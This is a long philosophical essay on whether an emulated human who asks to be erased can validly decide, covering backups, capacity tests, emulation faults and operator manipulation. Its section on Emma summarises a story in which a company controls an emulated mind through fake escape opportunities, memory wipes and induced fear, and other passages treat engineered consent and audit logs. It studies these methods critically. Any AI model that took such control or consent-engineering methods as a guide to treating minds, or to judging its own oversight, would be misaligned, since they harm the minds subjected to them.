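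The comparison with sleep works well for a paused instance. If the foundation paused A and then deleted her state, it would end her life just as surely as if it had deleted her while she was awake. The comparison works less well for Ana's backup, because the Ana it recorded three years ago went on living as A and as B. Deleting the backup while they are running mostly prevents a third branch from starting, which is closer to declining to make a copy than to killing someone who is asleep.

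Aaronson raises a version of this puzzle in which a climber makes backups of himself before a dangerous trip, comes home safely and finds them an expensive nuisance. Aaronson asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither, but doesn't answer. By his later principle it would be neither, because the climber still has everything the backups hold except what he has forgotten.

This changes if A and B are both gone and the backup is the only state left, because deleting it would remove the last chance that anyone could continue Ana's life. If someone started the backup, the person who woke up would have the same standing as A and B, and only she could then ask for her erasure. An operator who treats a backup as a mere file should therefore still treat starting it as a serious decision, because doing so creates somebody whom nobody could consult beforehand and whom the operator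 can't simply turn back into a file afterwards.

Until then, A and B both have a say about the file, because both of them were the person it records. On Lewis's view this is literally true of each, while on Cerullo's view both continue that person's consciousness. A wants to prevent a later restart, and B mainly needs the file as a backup, since nobody could restore her from anything else if her hardware failed tomorrow. These interests hardly conflict, because the foundation can save a new backup of B as she is today, which would protect her far better than a file that lacks her last three years. After that, B has little practical reason to keep the old file, though she might want it as a record of who she used to be.

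### "Lena" and the living original

Ana died before anyone ran an emulation of her, so the foundation never has to ask what the original Ana thinks now. It might have to if the scanning method had spared her brain.

"Lena", a short story by the British writer and programmer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first digital snapshot of a human brain, that of Miguel Acevedo. Other people run enormous numbers of copies and put them to work, starting each run with a routine that secures the copy's cooperation. The living Acevedo comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted, but the courts decide that he has no right to control how people use the snapshot.

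A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Lena by qntm* notes that the author has since written that the story isn't about uploading. The commenter reads it as a parable of slavery and labour rights. The story isn't evidence of what emulation would be like, but it is still useful as a moral case because Acevedo is in roughly A's position. He wants to end lives that began as his and now continue without him.

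There is a fair case that he has some authority over them. The snapshot came from his brain, and he agreed to the scan without knowing what people would do with it. We generally let people withdraw from research that turns out differently from what they expected. Unlike any of the copies, he also knows how the snapshot's character develops over decades of thought.

But a running copy is someone who has had experiences that Acevedo hasn't, not a sample he left at a laboratory. After decades of separate life, he may resemble a new copy less than A resembles B. Under the rule, he can't have the copy erased unless it asks. Aaronson's principle gives him a stronger case, since he has at least some claim to be the "owner", and a copy that has run for only an hour holds very little that the snapshot doesn't. I think this is a weakness in the principle rather than a reason to accept Acevedo's request.

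The same commenter finds it odd that the operators repeat the cooperation routine at every start, when they could run it once and save the result. Whatever the author's reason, starting afresh suits the operators, because no copy lives long enough to learn what Acevedo learned and ask for what he asks for. But the copies' silence is weak evidence that they want to go on. An operator who took the rule seriously would tell each running copy what has happened to the others and what Acevedo now thinks, and then ask it what it wants. His regret is good evidence of what an informed copy might say, but it can't replace the copy's own answer.

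Acevedo has a much stronger claim over the stored snapshot, because he was the person it records and preventing new starts ends no life in progress. Each new start makes another worker who had no choice about it. The running copies share his past up to the snapshot and should also be heard, but it is hard to see what they would lose if the operators stopped making more of them. So a living original should be able to stop new copies but not to kill existing ones.

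### Ana's three states

The foundation can't grant A's request as she made it, because it covers B, who hasn't agreed to be erased. The staff should tell A this directly rather than let her believe they are still considering it.

B's objection protects only B, so the foundation must still judge the part of the request that concerns A on its own merits. Until it decides, it should make no further copies of A, since each would be another person with her own decision to make.

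The staff should first save a new backup of B and then ask her whether they may erase the old one. If she agrees and A no longer wants the option of returning to the old backup, they can erase it. If B refuses, the choice is less clear, because erasing the file would override one of the two people with a claim to it, while keeping it would leave A exposed to the restart she fears. Keeping the file without starting it is the better default, because the foundation can still erase it later. But the staff would then have a duty to A to secure the file well, for example with an encryption key that no single person holds, and to tell her that it still exists.

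## Checking whether the emulated person is able to decide

A's request can cover only herself, and the staff have asked her what she hopes it will achieve. They still don't know whether she has capacity, the ability to make this particular decision. Doctors face the same uncertainty when a patient refuses a life-saving operation. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who declines an amputation because, she says, she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. She has grown more confused over the past year and now seems depressed. Appelbaum thinks she may still have capacity if she can do four things.

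### Four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out four abilities in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). A person with capacity can express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her own situation, and reason with it. A patient has understanding without appreciation if she accurately repeats what her doctor said about gangrene but believes that her own foot is fine.

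| Ability | What a doctor looks for | Questions for an emulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | A clear decision that the patient doesn't keep reversing | Which states do you want us to erase? Is that still your answer a few days later? |
| Understanding | An explanation of the condition and the options in the patient's own words | Which copies of you would remain? How does a pause differ from erasure? What could we change instead? |
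| Appreciation | Acceptance that the information is about her | What are you now, and who controls the hardware you run on? What would erasure do to you? Could any of the remedies help you? |
| Reasoning | A comparison of the options, with reasons | Why is erasure better for you than a pause? What would change your mind? |

The assessors don't have to agree with her answers. Appelbaum's reasoning test concerns how a patient reaches her decision, and patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable.

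Appreciation is probably the hardest of these to test in an emulated person, because her situation is so unusual. Dent (2026), in *To Die, To Sleep No More*, applies present-day law to an invented case, a dead man called Harry whose mind persists in deep space and spends every day looking for his lost son. An AI wants his consent to use his data. The law in the story requires Harry to grasp that he has no body and is dead to everyone on Earth. He asks sensible questions but never shows that he remembers what the AI has told him, and Dent thinks this limits how far he can show orderly thinking about it. The staff would create the same problem if they returned A to a saved state after each interview, because she would hear everything for the first time and could never show that she had taken it in.

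A might also say that she would live on in B. Some philosophers think people survive in their copies, so the assessors can't call this a delusion. They should check that she knows the facts both sides of that dispute accept, for example that B remembers nothing of A's last three years.

Appelbaum recommends presuming that people have capacity and finding otherwise only when their abilities are at the very bottom of the range. But people who lack capacity are easily missed in ordinary contact. In a study he cites of 302 medical inpatients, as many as 48% lacked capacity to consent to treatment, and their clinical team had identified only about a quarter of them. So the foundation can't infer much about A's capacity from her chatting normally with her technicians.

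### When a fault causes the wish

A's brain could also be wrong in ways that no hospital patient's is, because engineers built it from a scan. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe several ways this could happen. Software that traces a brain from images misses some connections, which could erase or distort memories. If the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons may fire together when they shouldn't. An emulation with too little detail could predispose someone to mental disorders, including ones not found in nature, and running it for years could do further damage. Any of these faults might make an emulated person want to die when the original would not have.

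Suppose the staff find such a fault in A. Whether she can still decide depends on what it has damaged.

If the fault is in the model of her body and she is in constant pain, she may want to die because of it and be able to explain this clearly. The fault has caused the wish, but the wish is a response to real suffering, and all four of her abilities may be intact. If missing connections have left her with a false memory that her sister is dead, she may reason well from that false belief. The staff can show her the evidence, and she lacks appreciation only if she can't take it in. If the fault makes the thought of erasure return every few minutes, and she can neither give a reason for it nor consider anything else, she can't reason about the decision.

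Human wishes have physical causes too, and we don't treat a patient's choice as void just because a scan could locate its origin. So finding a fault shouldn't by itself disqualify A from deciding. But the foundation could try to repair the fault, which matters because her directive applies only when no remedy is in sight.

B inherited every error in the original scan but wants to go on, and A's distress did not begin until 22 months after the split. Both facts count against a scan error as the whole explanation, though slow damage could show up in one instance before the other. Somebody may also have changed the software on A's server. The staff should compare the settings the two instances run on, which they can do without access to anyone's thoughts.

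### Looking for the fault

The easiest check is to compare A with records of Ana from before the scan, such as letters, medical notes, recordings and friends' memories. The comparison can reveal a decade of missing memories, a new phobia or an old pattern of depression. It can also show whether A's reasons fit what Ana cared about. The directive is part of that evidence, because it shows that Ana could imagine wanting erasure while she still had a biological body.

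Differences from the records are harder to interpret. Linssen and Koene expect a person's personality, needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading simply because her life has changed so much, and A has also had at least three subjective years to change her mind. A close match doesn't prove capacity either. A perfectly faithful emulation of someone in a psychotic episode would also have the psychosis, and might well lack capacity because of it.

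Functional tests of fidelity measure more precisely how well an emulation matches its original. Some measure activity in the network, such as how often neurons fire and whether too many fire in step. Others are ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning, attention and language, along with questions about the person's own past. The emulation's results should match the original's rather than be high, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. Because uploading itself may change people, Linssen and Koene suggest giving the tests straight afterwards to provide a baseline for later comparison.

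If the foundation did this with Ana, it can see whether A's working memory or planning has deteriorated since. A decline in either would matter, because she needs both to compare her options. But good scores can't prove that she is able to decide. Linssen and Koene chose their tests to find out whether an emulation works like its original, and they call even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging that. Nobody knows which scores are good enough. A person can also remember a string of letters perfectly and still be too despairing to imagine that next month could be better.

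There is also little experience to draw on. According to *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, the non-profit where Linssen and Koene work, nobody has yet validated a working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The foundation plans to build artificial brains whose function it knows and have researchers try to reconstruct them from simulated scans. That would show which methods fail and why, although success on an artificial brain wouldn't guarantee success on a real one.

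The most informative check is to repair the fault and ask A again. Similarly, Appelbaum recommends that doctors look for and treat whatever is impairing a patient, such as fever, lack of oxygen or sedation, before anyone else decides for her, unless the matter is urgent.

If A still asks for erasure after the repair, and can explain why, the fault wasn't the whole reason for her request. If she has stopped asking but is still in distress, the staff should suspect that they have removed the wish and left its cause. If the distress lifts and she withdraws the request, the repair has shown what caused her wish, but not that she was unable to judge her life as it was before the repair. Similarly, a patient who stops asking to die once her pain is under control wasn't necessarily incompetent while she was in pain.

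### From wanting to die to being unable to decide

These checks are useless if the assessors treat the request itself as proof of incapacity. They might reason that A wants to die, that only a disturbed person would want this, and that a disturbed person can't decide. No request to die could then count as competent, however the person answered the questions in the table.

*Assessment of decision-making capacity in patients requesting assisted suicide* (Shaw, Trachsel and Elger, 2018) argues that it is wrong to assume that people with mental health problems, including depression, can't consent to assisted suicide. The figures in Appelbaum support this. About 20 to 25% of patients admitted to hospital with depression have an impairment in at least one element of competence, compared with roughly half of those admitted with acute schizophrenia, and milder depression may not affect capacity at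 all. These studies show that assessors can't infer incapacity from the diagnosis, but they concerned consent to treatment and research, so they don't show that the same share of patients could competently ask to die.

Courts have also been wary of the inference. Dent recounts an English case, *In re C*, in which a man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia refused the amputation of his leg. He accepted that he might die, and the court held that he had the capacity to refuse.

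But an illness can both produce the wish to die and supply fluent reasons for it. *Notes on psychiatrist liability around the world regarding suicide* says it is difficult to establish whether such a wish is rational or the product of illness. The psychiatrist John Peteet, in Psychiatric News' *Measuring Capacity in Cases of Physician-Assisted Dying*, says that emotional as well as cognitive elements matter to capacity when someone asks for help to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* notes that some accounts add a person's values to the usual four abilities. A could score well on understanding and still be unable to feel that anything in the future might matter to her.

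Assessors can take this seriously without circular reasoning if they rely on evidence other than the request itself. They might find that A can't describe a single good day she had before the distress began, or that she dismisses every remedy before hearing what it is. They can also ask whether they would accept the same quality of reasoning from someone who wanted to continue existing.

Many experts also think the test should be stricter when the consequences are worse. Appelbaum defends this "sliding scale", which has critics, and would require the woman with the gangrenous foot to perform relatively well. A stricter test seems right for A too, but the standard needs an upper limit. If the assessors raise it each time she meets it, they have returned to the circular inference. They should therefore write down before the interviews what she would have to show. Refusing her also has grave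 consequences, since it may leave her in a misery that has no natural end.

Emulations allow a technical version of this circular reasoning, in which assessors conclude that A's emulation must be faulty because she wants to die. This is hard to refute because every emulation simplifies the brain, so anyone who searches long enough will find a discrepancy. Assessors should have to show how a particular fault damages a particular ability before they count it against her.

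### Assisted dying for psychiatric illness

The nearest human precedent is assisted dying for people whose suffering is psychiatric. The Netherlands has allowed it since the 1990s. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* (van Veen, Widdershoven and colleagues, 2022) lists capacity among the general requirements. Dutch doctors must report each case to a regional review committee, and the committees publish some case summaries.

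Kim, De Vries and Peteet (2016), in *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands*, reviewed 66 of these summaries from 2011 to 2014. Depression was the main psychiatric problem in 36 cases, but many patients had several conditions, and 37 of the reports mention isolation or loneliness. The doctors disagreed with one another in 16 cases (24%). Eight of the disagreements were about competence and 13 were about whether the condition was hopeless, and some involved both. In most of the 16 cases, the death went ahead with the disagreement unresolved, and the committees addressed it in their assessment only twice.

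Two cases suggest that a person can want to die and still be able to make that decision. One patient, a widow in her seventies, had agreed with her husband years earlier that neither would live without the other. After his death she described her life as a "living hell". A consultant reported that she wasn't depressed and that she ate and slept well, followed the news and kept busy. Another patient had a legal guardian, but two independent consultants, one of them a psychiatrist, judged the patient competent to make this decision.

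The 24% is a poor guide to how often assessors would disagree about A. All 66 patients had found a doctor willing to help, so the figure leaves out patients whose assessors agreed that they lacked capacity and those who gave up after a refusal. Competence was in dispute in 12% of these deaths, but the share among everyone who asked could be very different. Kim and colleagues also had only the committees' plain-language summaries, and in 65% of these the section assessing the doctor's conduct contained nothing specific to the case.

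Newer Dutch studies rely on the same kind of record. Bosma, Mink and colleagues (2024) also reviewed published cases in *The Dutch practice of euthanasia and assisted suicide*. For *Euthanasia and assisted suicide of patients with psychiatric disorders in the Netherlands*, Lucente, Pietrini and Cristea (2025) collected the summaries available for 2021 to 2023 and translated them with ChatGPT. These studies add more recent cases, but case summaries can't show how many people asked and failed the assessment.

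*Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability* examines nine cases of people with such a disability, autism or both. Its findings agree with Kim's, and it stresses how much responsibility falls on the individual doctor. Under the Dutch code of practice, the test is whether the patient can understand her situation and prognosis, consider alternatives and assess the implications, but the doctor judges how well the patient must be able to do these things.

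Studies of capacity assessment in general suggest that these judgments are unreliable without clear criteria. Appelbaum cites an experiment in which five doctors watched videotaped assessments and agreed about as often as they would by chance. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.14. It rose to 0.46 when researchers gave doctors specific legal standards. Psychiatrists have also had doubts about assessing people who want to hasten death. In an Oregon survey cited in *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide*, only 6% were very confident and 43% somewhat confident.

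A's assessors will have the advantage of seeing how B, a second Ana, has fared from the same starting point, but they won't have seen anyone like A before. They should use a fixed set of questions and record the reasons for each answer they give, so that if they disagree, it is at least clear what they disagree about.

### Reading her state

The foundation has reason to interview A even though it stores the value of every variable in her emulation. Linssen and Koene say that advanced decoding tools would make it comparatively easy for outsiders to get at an emulated person's memories and mental states, but that researchers can't yet, in general, read the meaning of neural firing. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, a $100,000 prize for the first to decode a non-trivial memory or other learned function from a static map of a brain's connections had not been won by the end of 2025.

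With better tools, the staff might detect that A's neurons are firing in step, that she is in severe pain when she claims to be comfortable, or that she says she understands what a pause is while picturing something else. These findings would help them decide what to repair and what to explain again.

A direct reading of *capacity* would be much harder to trust. To build a capacity detector, engineers would need brain states from people already sorted into capable and incapable through interviews. As Appelbaum acknowledges, there is no clear standard for checking those interviews, so the detector could learn the interviewers' mistakes. If the interviewers tended to rate anyone who wanted to die as less capable, the detector would do the same, but its results would look more scientific. And if the engineers had trained the detector on healthy emulations, a fault in A's model could itself cause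 the detector to misread her.

Reading her state would also expose every thought she has chosen to keep to herself. The staff should ask her permission and shouldn't treat a refusal as a symptom.

### Restarting her ten times

The foundation could also save A's state, run it ten times and count how often she asks for erasure. Suppose she asks in nine of the ten runs.

Ten runs of the emulation with the same starting state, surroundings and random numbers would be identical, so ten requests for erasure would be no more informative than one. The staff would have to vary something, perhaps the random numbers or the person who talks to the emulated person. If each run then has the same independent chance of producing the request, nine requests in ten runs are compatible with a chance anywhere from about 56% to more than 99% (95% confidence interval).

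Despite that wide range, the staff can be fairly sure that the wish is stable when they run the emulation from that state under the conditions they tried. If the request were a passing glitch that arose in only 20% of runs, the chance of seeing exactly nine requests in ten runs would be about four in a million.

But a person may repeat a request consistently and still lack the capacity to decide. Every restart begins from the same saved state, so it inherits any damage in that state. Suppose the staff think it equally likely that A has capacity and that a fault has destroyed her ability to reason. Suppose also that she would repeat the request in 90% of runs either way. The chance of seeing exactly nine requests in ten runs is then about 39% under both hypotheses, so that result leaves them equally likely. A low count wouldn't settle the question either, because a capable person who is torn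 might ask in only five runs out of ten.

A more useful experiment would change one suspected fault in half the runs. Linssen and Koene note that engineers can easily run versions of an emulation with different time steps or numerical precision and compare them. If A asked for erasure in all five runs with long time steps and in none with short ones, the time step would probably be a cause of her wish. The staff would still have to find out whether the long time steps made her suffer, so that her wish was a sensible response, or prevented her from thinking about that wish.

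The larger objection to all these experiments is that each run may be a person who suffers. If each of the ten runs lasts a subjective day, the staff create ten more days of severe distress. At A's present speed, this would take 2.4 hours with all the runs going at once. Afterwards there are nine more people asking to be erased and one who isn't. Each can agree only to her own erasure, so the foundation can't delete all ten. A could agree to the experiment in advance, and every run would remember agreeing, but the tenth might still want to continue. Stopping each run after a minute would reduce the suffering, but it would mostly test A's first reaction.

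The foundation can learn about stability with much less effort by asking A herself on different days. Appelbaum recommends evaluating a patient at least twice, at different times where possible, before deciding that they lack capacity. Unlike the restarted copies, A will remember the earlier conversation and can say what she has thought of since.

### Assessing A

Suppose the staff slow A to human speed and interview her twice, a week apart. A friend she trusts sits in, because Appelbaum finds that a familiar person can help when fear makes it hard to understand. B would be a poor choice, since A has asked the foundation to erase her.

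At the first interview A rejects a pause because she thinks she would be dimly aware and alone throughout. This is a failure of understanding that the staff can correct. With her permission they pause her for a minute and resume her, and she finds that she noticed nothing. A week later she correctly explains the difference between a pause and erasure. She still refuses a pause because she is afraid that someone will restart her after the present staff have gone. The staff can't rule this out, so they can't call her fear irrational.

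She knows that she is an emulation, that the foundation controls her hardware, and that B and the backup would remain if it erased her. When the staff ask what would change her mind, she says she would reconsider if they found and fixed the cause of her distress. That answer strongly suggests she is able to decide, because someone too despairing to imagine any better future would struggle to give it.

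A also insists that B is in agony without knowing it. B denies this, and nothing in B's behaviour suggests it. If A can't consider the evidence, she may lack the capacity to judge how B's life is going. But capacity is specific to each decision, and this belief need not affect A's understanding of her own life.

Functional tests then show that A's working memory is worse than it was soon after she was first started, and that some of her neurons fire in step. She can still compare her options with written notes, so the staff have no reason yet to find that she lacks capacity. They should tell her about the fault and offer to repair it. If she accepts, they should wait until the effects are clear and ask her again. If she declines, they should put the same four sets of questions to her about the repair. In the Dutch review, 37 of the 66 patients had refused at least some treatment, partly because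 they doubted it would work or feared side effects. A could have either reason for not wanting the foundation's engineers to adjust her brain.

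## Checking whether the operator has caused the request

A's request is voluntary only if nobody has coerced, deceived or manipulated her into making it. If the foundation's engineers had already changed her brain without telling her, she would have a strong reason to keep them away from it. The interviews in which she explained what a pause is and compared her options can't rule out such a change. They test how she reasons from her beliefs and feelings to a decision, but an operator could have caused those beliefs and feelings.

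A doctor who suspects that relatives are pressing a patient to die can ask them to leave the room. The patient can then speak freely, telephone a friend or ask to see another doctor. Her relatives may have lied to her, but they can't alter her mind directly, and they lose much of their influence once they leave. In A's case, the foundation controls her surroundings and her means of contacting others. It chooses what she reads and who visits her, and it could change her moods and memories directly.

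### How far she depends on the operator

Emulated persons easily meet the definition of vulnerability that Chomanski takes from Vrousalis, but he also treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. Someone is less vulnerable if several independent parties could supply what she needs, if it matters less to her, or if rules limit when those parties may withhold it.

A is close to the extreme on all three counts. She needs company, truthful information and a working brain, she can get them only from the foundation, and nothing we have supposed so far limits its discretion. This doesn't show that the foundation has manipulated her, because people can depend entirely on someone and still be well looked after. But it does suggest reducing her dependence before anyone asks her again. Her answer will depend less on what the foundation wants if another operator offers to take her, or if the foundation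 gives up its power to cut off her visitors.

To test when it is acceptable to create someone so dependent, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child instantly. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world reliably does what justice requires, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. In the real world, whether it is permissible depends on what stops people from abusing such power.

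Suppose we extend the story so that the child grows up and asks Balthasar to press the kill switch. Balthasar knows whether he has ever touched the mood control, but nobody else does, including the person asking. Even an honest operator would therefore need a way to prove its honesty to others.

Chomanski acknowledges that adults often accept vulnerability willingly, as friends and airline passengers do, whereas an emulation can't agree to its own creation. Ana did partly agree, because she had her brain scanned knowing that somebody would have to run her. But that is hardly agreement to secret editing, and she can't stop depending on whoever runs her, as a passenger can by choosing not to fly again.

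### Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes in detail what an operator could do with this much control. In its story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind creates an emulation named Emma and tries to make her safe and useful. OpenMind builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers rather than copying one person. It sets many of her parameters to the volunteers' averages, so at first she can barely think. After the equivalent of millions of years of processing, she has the abilities of an ordinary adult.

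OpenMind then repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped into the real world, and gives her fake opportunities to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. Even when she behaves well, it regularly erases her memory in case she is forming a plan. Whenever she has unwelcome thoughts, it makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear until the thoughts stop. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her new values survive. It finds that she does office work best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday.

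By the end of the training, Emma's values feel authentic to her, and OpenMind has made her averse to reflecting on them. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

Bradley and Saad use the story to illustrate ten kinds of wrong, including deception, brainwashing, surveillance and exploitation. They don't predict that a typical emulation would go through everything in it. But an operator could use any of OpenMind's techniques separately, and some would require little more than control over what the emulated person sees and hears.

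### Consent that the operator has produced

OpenMind might reply that Emma agrees to her treatment. It could certainly arrange for her to say, when asked, how much she enjoys filing tax returns. Bradley and Saad give several reasons why this wouldn't justify what it did:

- Her consent comes too late. OpenMind would need her permission for the process that produces her permission.
- She doesn't know what she is agreeing to, since the process depends on deceiving her.
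- The treatment would normally do her severe harm and isn't mainly for her benefit. We ask for better evidence of consent when someone gives a kidney to a stranger than when she has a routine procedure for her own good.
- Her mind changes so much along the way that agreement at one point doesn't show agreement later.

That argument is about consent to training rather than requests to die, but an operator that can make an emulated person consent can also make them ask to be erased. The comparison with kidney donation needs adjusting, because erasure might mainly benefit the person who asks. The more the operator stands to gain, therefore, the stronger the evidence should be. The problem of timing is also less severe for Ana than for Emma, because Ana spent 62 years forming her values before any operator could interfere with them, while Emma had no life before OpenMind.

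An obvious objection is that nobody chooses her own upbringing, and parents, schools and advertisers shape what everyone wants. On this view, it should not matter that a wish came from an engineer.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that there is nothing wrong with creating artificial servants that want to serve, provided they enjoy it and their desires would survive careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. They use Douglas Adams's example of a talking cow that is eager for diners at a restaurant to eat it. They think its makers have wronged it by giving it so little self-respect that it values its life less than a stranger's dinner. They also doubt that the cow can properly consent, because it never had a chance to discover other values.

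Schwitzgebel and Garza find the case of Sun Probe harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first thought is to dive into the sun on a scientific mission, and it believes it has chosen this freely. They admit that they find something fitting in this. But they compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, gradually chooses a career as a solar scientist and then makes the same dive for the same reasons. The two probes might be physically and psychologically identical apart from their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza still think Second Probe's choice is more its own, because it had time to consider other ways of living.

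If they are right, nobody could establish whether A's wish is her own by examining her present state, however closely. Her account of how she came to want erasure wouldn't settle the question either, because the foundation could have edited her memories. An assessor would need records of what happened to her.

Petersen's test of reflection works only if the person can still reflect properly. Emma might pass it only because OpenMind has made her dislike examining her values. But the test is still useful once an assessor has ruled out such tampering. An outside cause doesn't by itself disqualify A's wish, any more than a physical one does.

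Other writers disagree about how much design is acceptable. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing artificial minds with moral status to be willing servants violates their autonomy. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give a mind particular motives, but they warn that informed consent can't reliably protect even minds as capable as adult humans when somebody has engineered the consent. The issue is simpler for an emulated person, because she already has her own motives and an operator that makes her servile replaces them.

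### An operator can gain from either wish

An operator that wants to save money would benefit if the emulated person asked for erasure. It could lower her mood directly, cancel her visitors, let her surroundings decay or falsely tell her that everyone she knew had died. An operator that wants to keep a worker would benefit if she wished to continue, and could raise her mood or make her feel that she lives for her work.

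One edit might serve both purposes. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. They object that his desires depend entirely on his owner's, so if the owner changes his mind for no good reason, the butler's desires must change too. An emulated person edited to be like this would want to live while she was profitable and might ask to be erased as soon as she became a burden. An assessor should therefore ask what she would want if the operator gained nothing either way.

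A manufactured wish to live is harder to detect because it never leads to a request, so assessors who investigate only requests for erasure will miss people whose operators have removed their wish to be erased. Someone should therefore also check on emulated persons who seem contented. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humanlike*, argues that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should have both the capacity and the inclination to rebel if mistreated. An emulation of a human being ought to start with both. If she can't remember ever refusing the operator anything, an assessor should find out why.

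Copying makes manipulation much easier. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack. An operator can also get the request it wants without finding a weakness. Suppose it runs 500 copies of a person and has a slightly different conversation with each. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of asking for erasure, the chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The operator can then delete the copies that wanted to live and present only one that asked for erasure.

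Nobody has edited the surviving copy, and the conversation she remembers may have been honest. Her wish to be erased may be as authentic as the other copies' wish to live. But the operator manipulated which copy survived, and if each instance decides for herself, it killed hundreds of people who had not asked to be erased. An assessor who interviewed only the survivor could not discover this.

### When bad treatment is the reason

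An emulated person may ask for erasure because the operator treats her badly, for example by making her work all day and never letting her speak to anyone else. If the operator grants the request, it erases its victim, who is also the best witness to what it did. Other operators could learn that they can get rid of someone by making her miserable enough. If the operator refuses because the mistreatment makes her request unreliable, she stays with the people who mistreat her.

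Both answers assume that her treatment can't change. Under a better rule, the operator stops the mistreatment or hands her over to someone who will treat her well, she gets time to recover, and then somebody other than the operator asks again what she wants. The operator shouldn't regard this as a favour. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that if artificial beings owe us their existence, we probably owe them more than we owe strangers.

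The rule also means that assessors don't have to determine what the operator intended, which they often couldn't do. An operator might isolate someone so that she will ask to die, which is coercion, or might run her so fast that she gets lonely, without ever thinking about the effect, which isn't. The operator has caused her request either way, and the remedy in both cases is to give her company.

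If the remedy works and she wants to live, erasing her would have been a terrible mistake. If she is treated better and still wants to be erased, the past mistreatment shouldn't disqualify her request. A woman who is badly injured in an attack can still refuse surgery, even though she needs it because of the attack. Otherwise, mistreating someone once would permanently take away her right to make this decision.

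An operator can also fake a remedy. Bradley and Saad observe that OpenMind's incentive is to keep Emma from *appearing* to suffer, which isn't the same as preventing her suffering. It could paint the walls, coach her before each inspection or edit out her complaints. So someone independent has to confirm that her treatment has really changed.

The operator may refuse to change, and it may be that nobody can make it hand her over. If her request counts only after a remedy, the operator can block it forever by providing none. The rule therefore needs a deadline, set in her subjective time, and outsiders should try to get her out before then. She may want to be paused meanwhile, preferably with her state stored on somebody else's hardware.

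Once the deadline has passed, assessors should judge her request by the life she actually has. Wanting to escape cruelty that nobody will stop is a reasonable response to the facts, and keeping her there because her choice isn't free would punish her for what the operator did. However, her request doesn't excuse the operator. A kidnapper who makes a captive's life unbearable can't defend killing her by saying that she begged for it. Erasure may then be the best outcome still available to her, even though the operator wrongs her by having left nothing better. (OpenMind's best defence for destroying copies of Emma, that its other harms had made their lives worse than death, has the same flaw, because it admits the other harms.)

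The deadline also has a drawback, because an operator that knows about it could mistreat an emulated person and wait for it to pass. This is a good reason for someone outside the operator to make the decision and impose any penalty, but not for making the emulated person wait longer.

If the operator has done everything it can and the damage is permanent, the emulated person is in much the same position as any patient with an incurable condition. Assessors can then judge the request as they would any other.

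### What an outside assessor would need

The operator should keep a log of every change to the emulated person's brain, speed and surroundings, and of every message it sends her. The log should also list every copy the operator starts or ends, because otherwise the trick with 500 copies would leave no trace. If the log shows that somebody lowered her mood a week before she first asked for erasure, the assessor can start by investigating that change.

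The weakness is that the operator writes the log. The operator can make it harder to rewrite unnoticed by regularly sending an outsider a digital fingerprint of the file, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the contents. Nobody can run a person from a fingerprint, so this doesn't create another backup to steal. But fingerprints can't reveal anything the operator left out from the start. The assessor could compare the log with the electricity bills, since 500 copies need far more power than one. Chomanski suggests monitoring energy use to find secret emulation laboratories, and the same method could expose secret copies. Even a complete and truthful log might not reveal subtle pressure, such as a member of staff complaining about the cost of electricity every morning.

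**A comparison with an unaltered backup.** Replaying the person's life from the backup is a more exact test than comparing the two files directly, which would show very little because ordinary life also changes a brain. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to recompute their final states exactly, including random numbers and what users typed. With equally full records, an assessor could start Ana's backup, feed it everything A has experienced and see whether it ends up in A's present state. A mismatch would show that somebody had changed her without recording it, or that the records were incomplete.

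The problem, as with restarting A ten times, is that the replay would be a person who would have to live through all of A's distress again. No assessor should do that to check a log. Replaying a single day would be less cruel, but it would test only that day. The method also can't detect lies, because a replay would repeat every lie the foundation told A. And if the operator had altered the backup too, the replay would start from the altered version.

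Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of later changes and approve or veto them. In Ana's case, the assessor could more easily ask B, who is already running and remembers the same 62 years. B could say whether A's reasons sound like her. But she has lived apart from A for three years, the same foundation controls her, and she knows that A wanted it to erase her, so her opinion can't be decisive.

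For the assessor to interview A privately, the foundation would have to pause her and move her state to hardware that the assessor controls. Asking its staff to leave the simulated room wouldn't help, because they run the room. The foundation shouldn't keep a copy that it can start, because it could then discard the A who complained and carry on with the one who hadn't yet spoken to anyone. A shouldn't have to return if she says she is afraid to.

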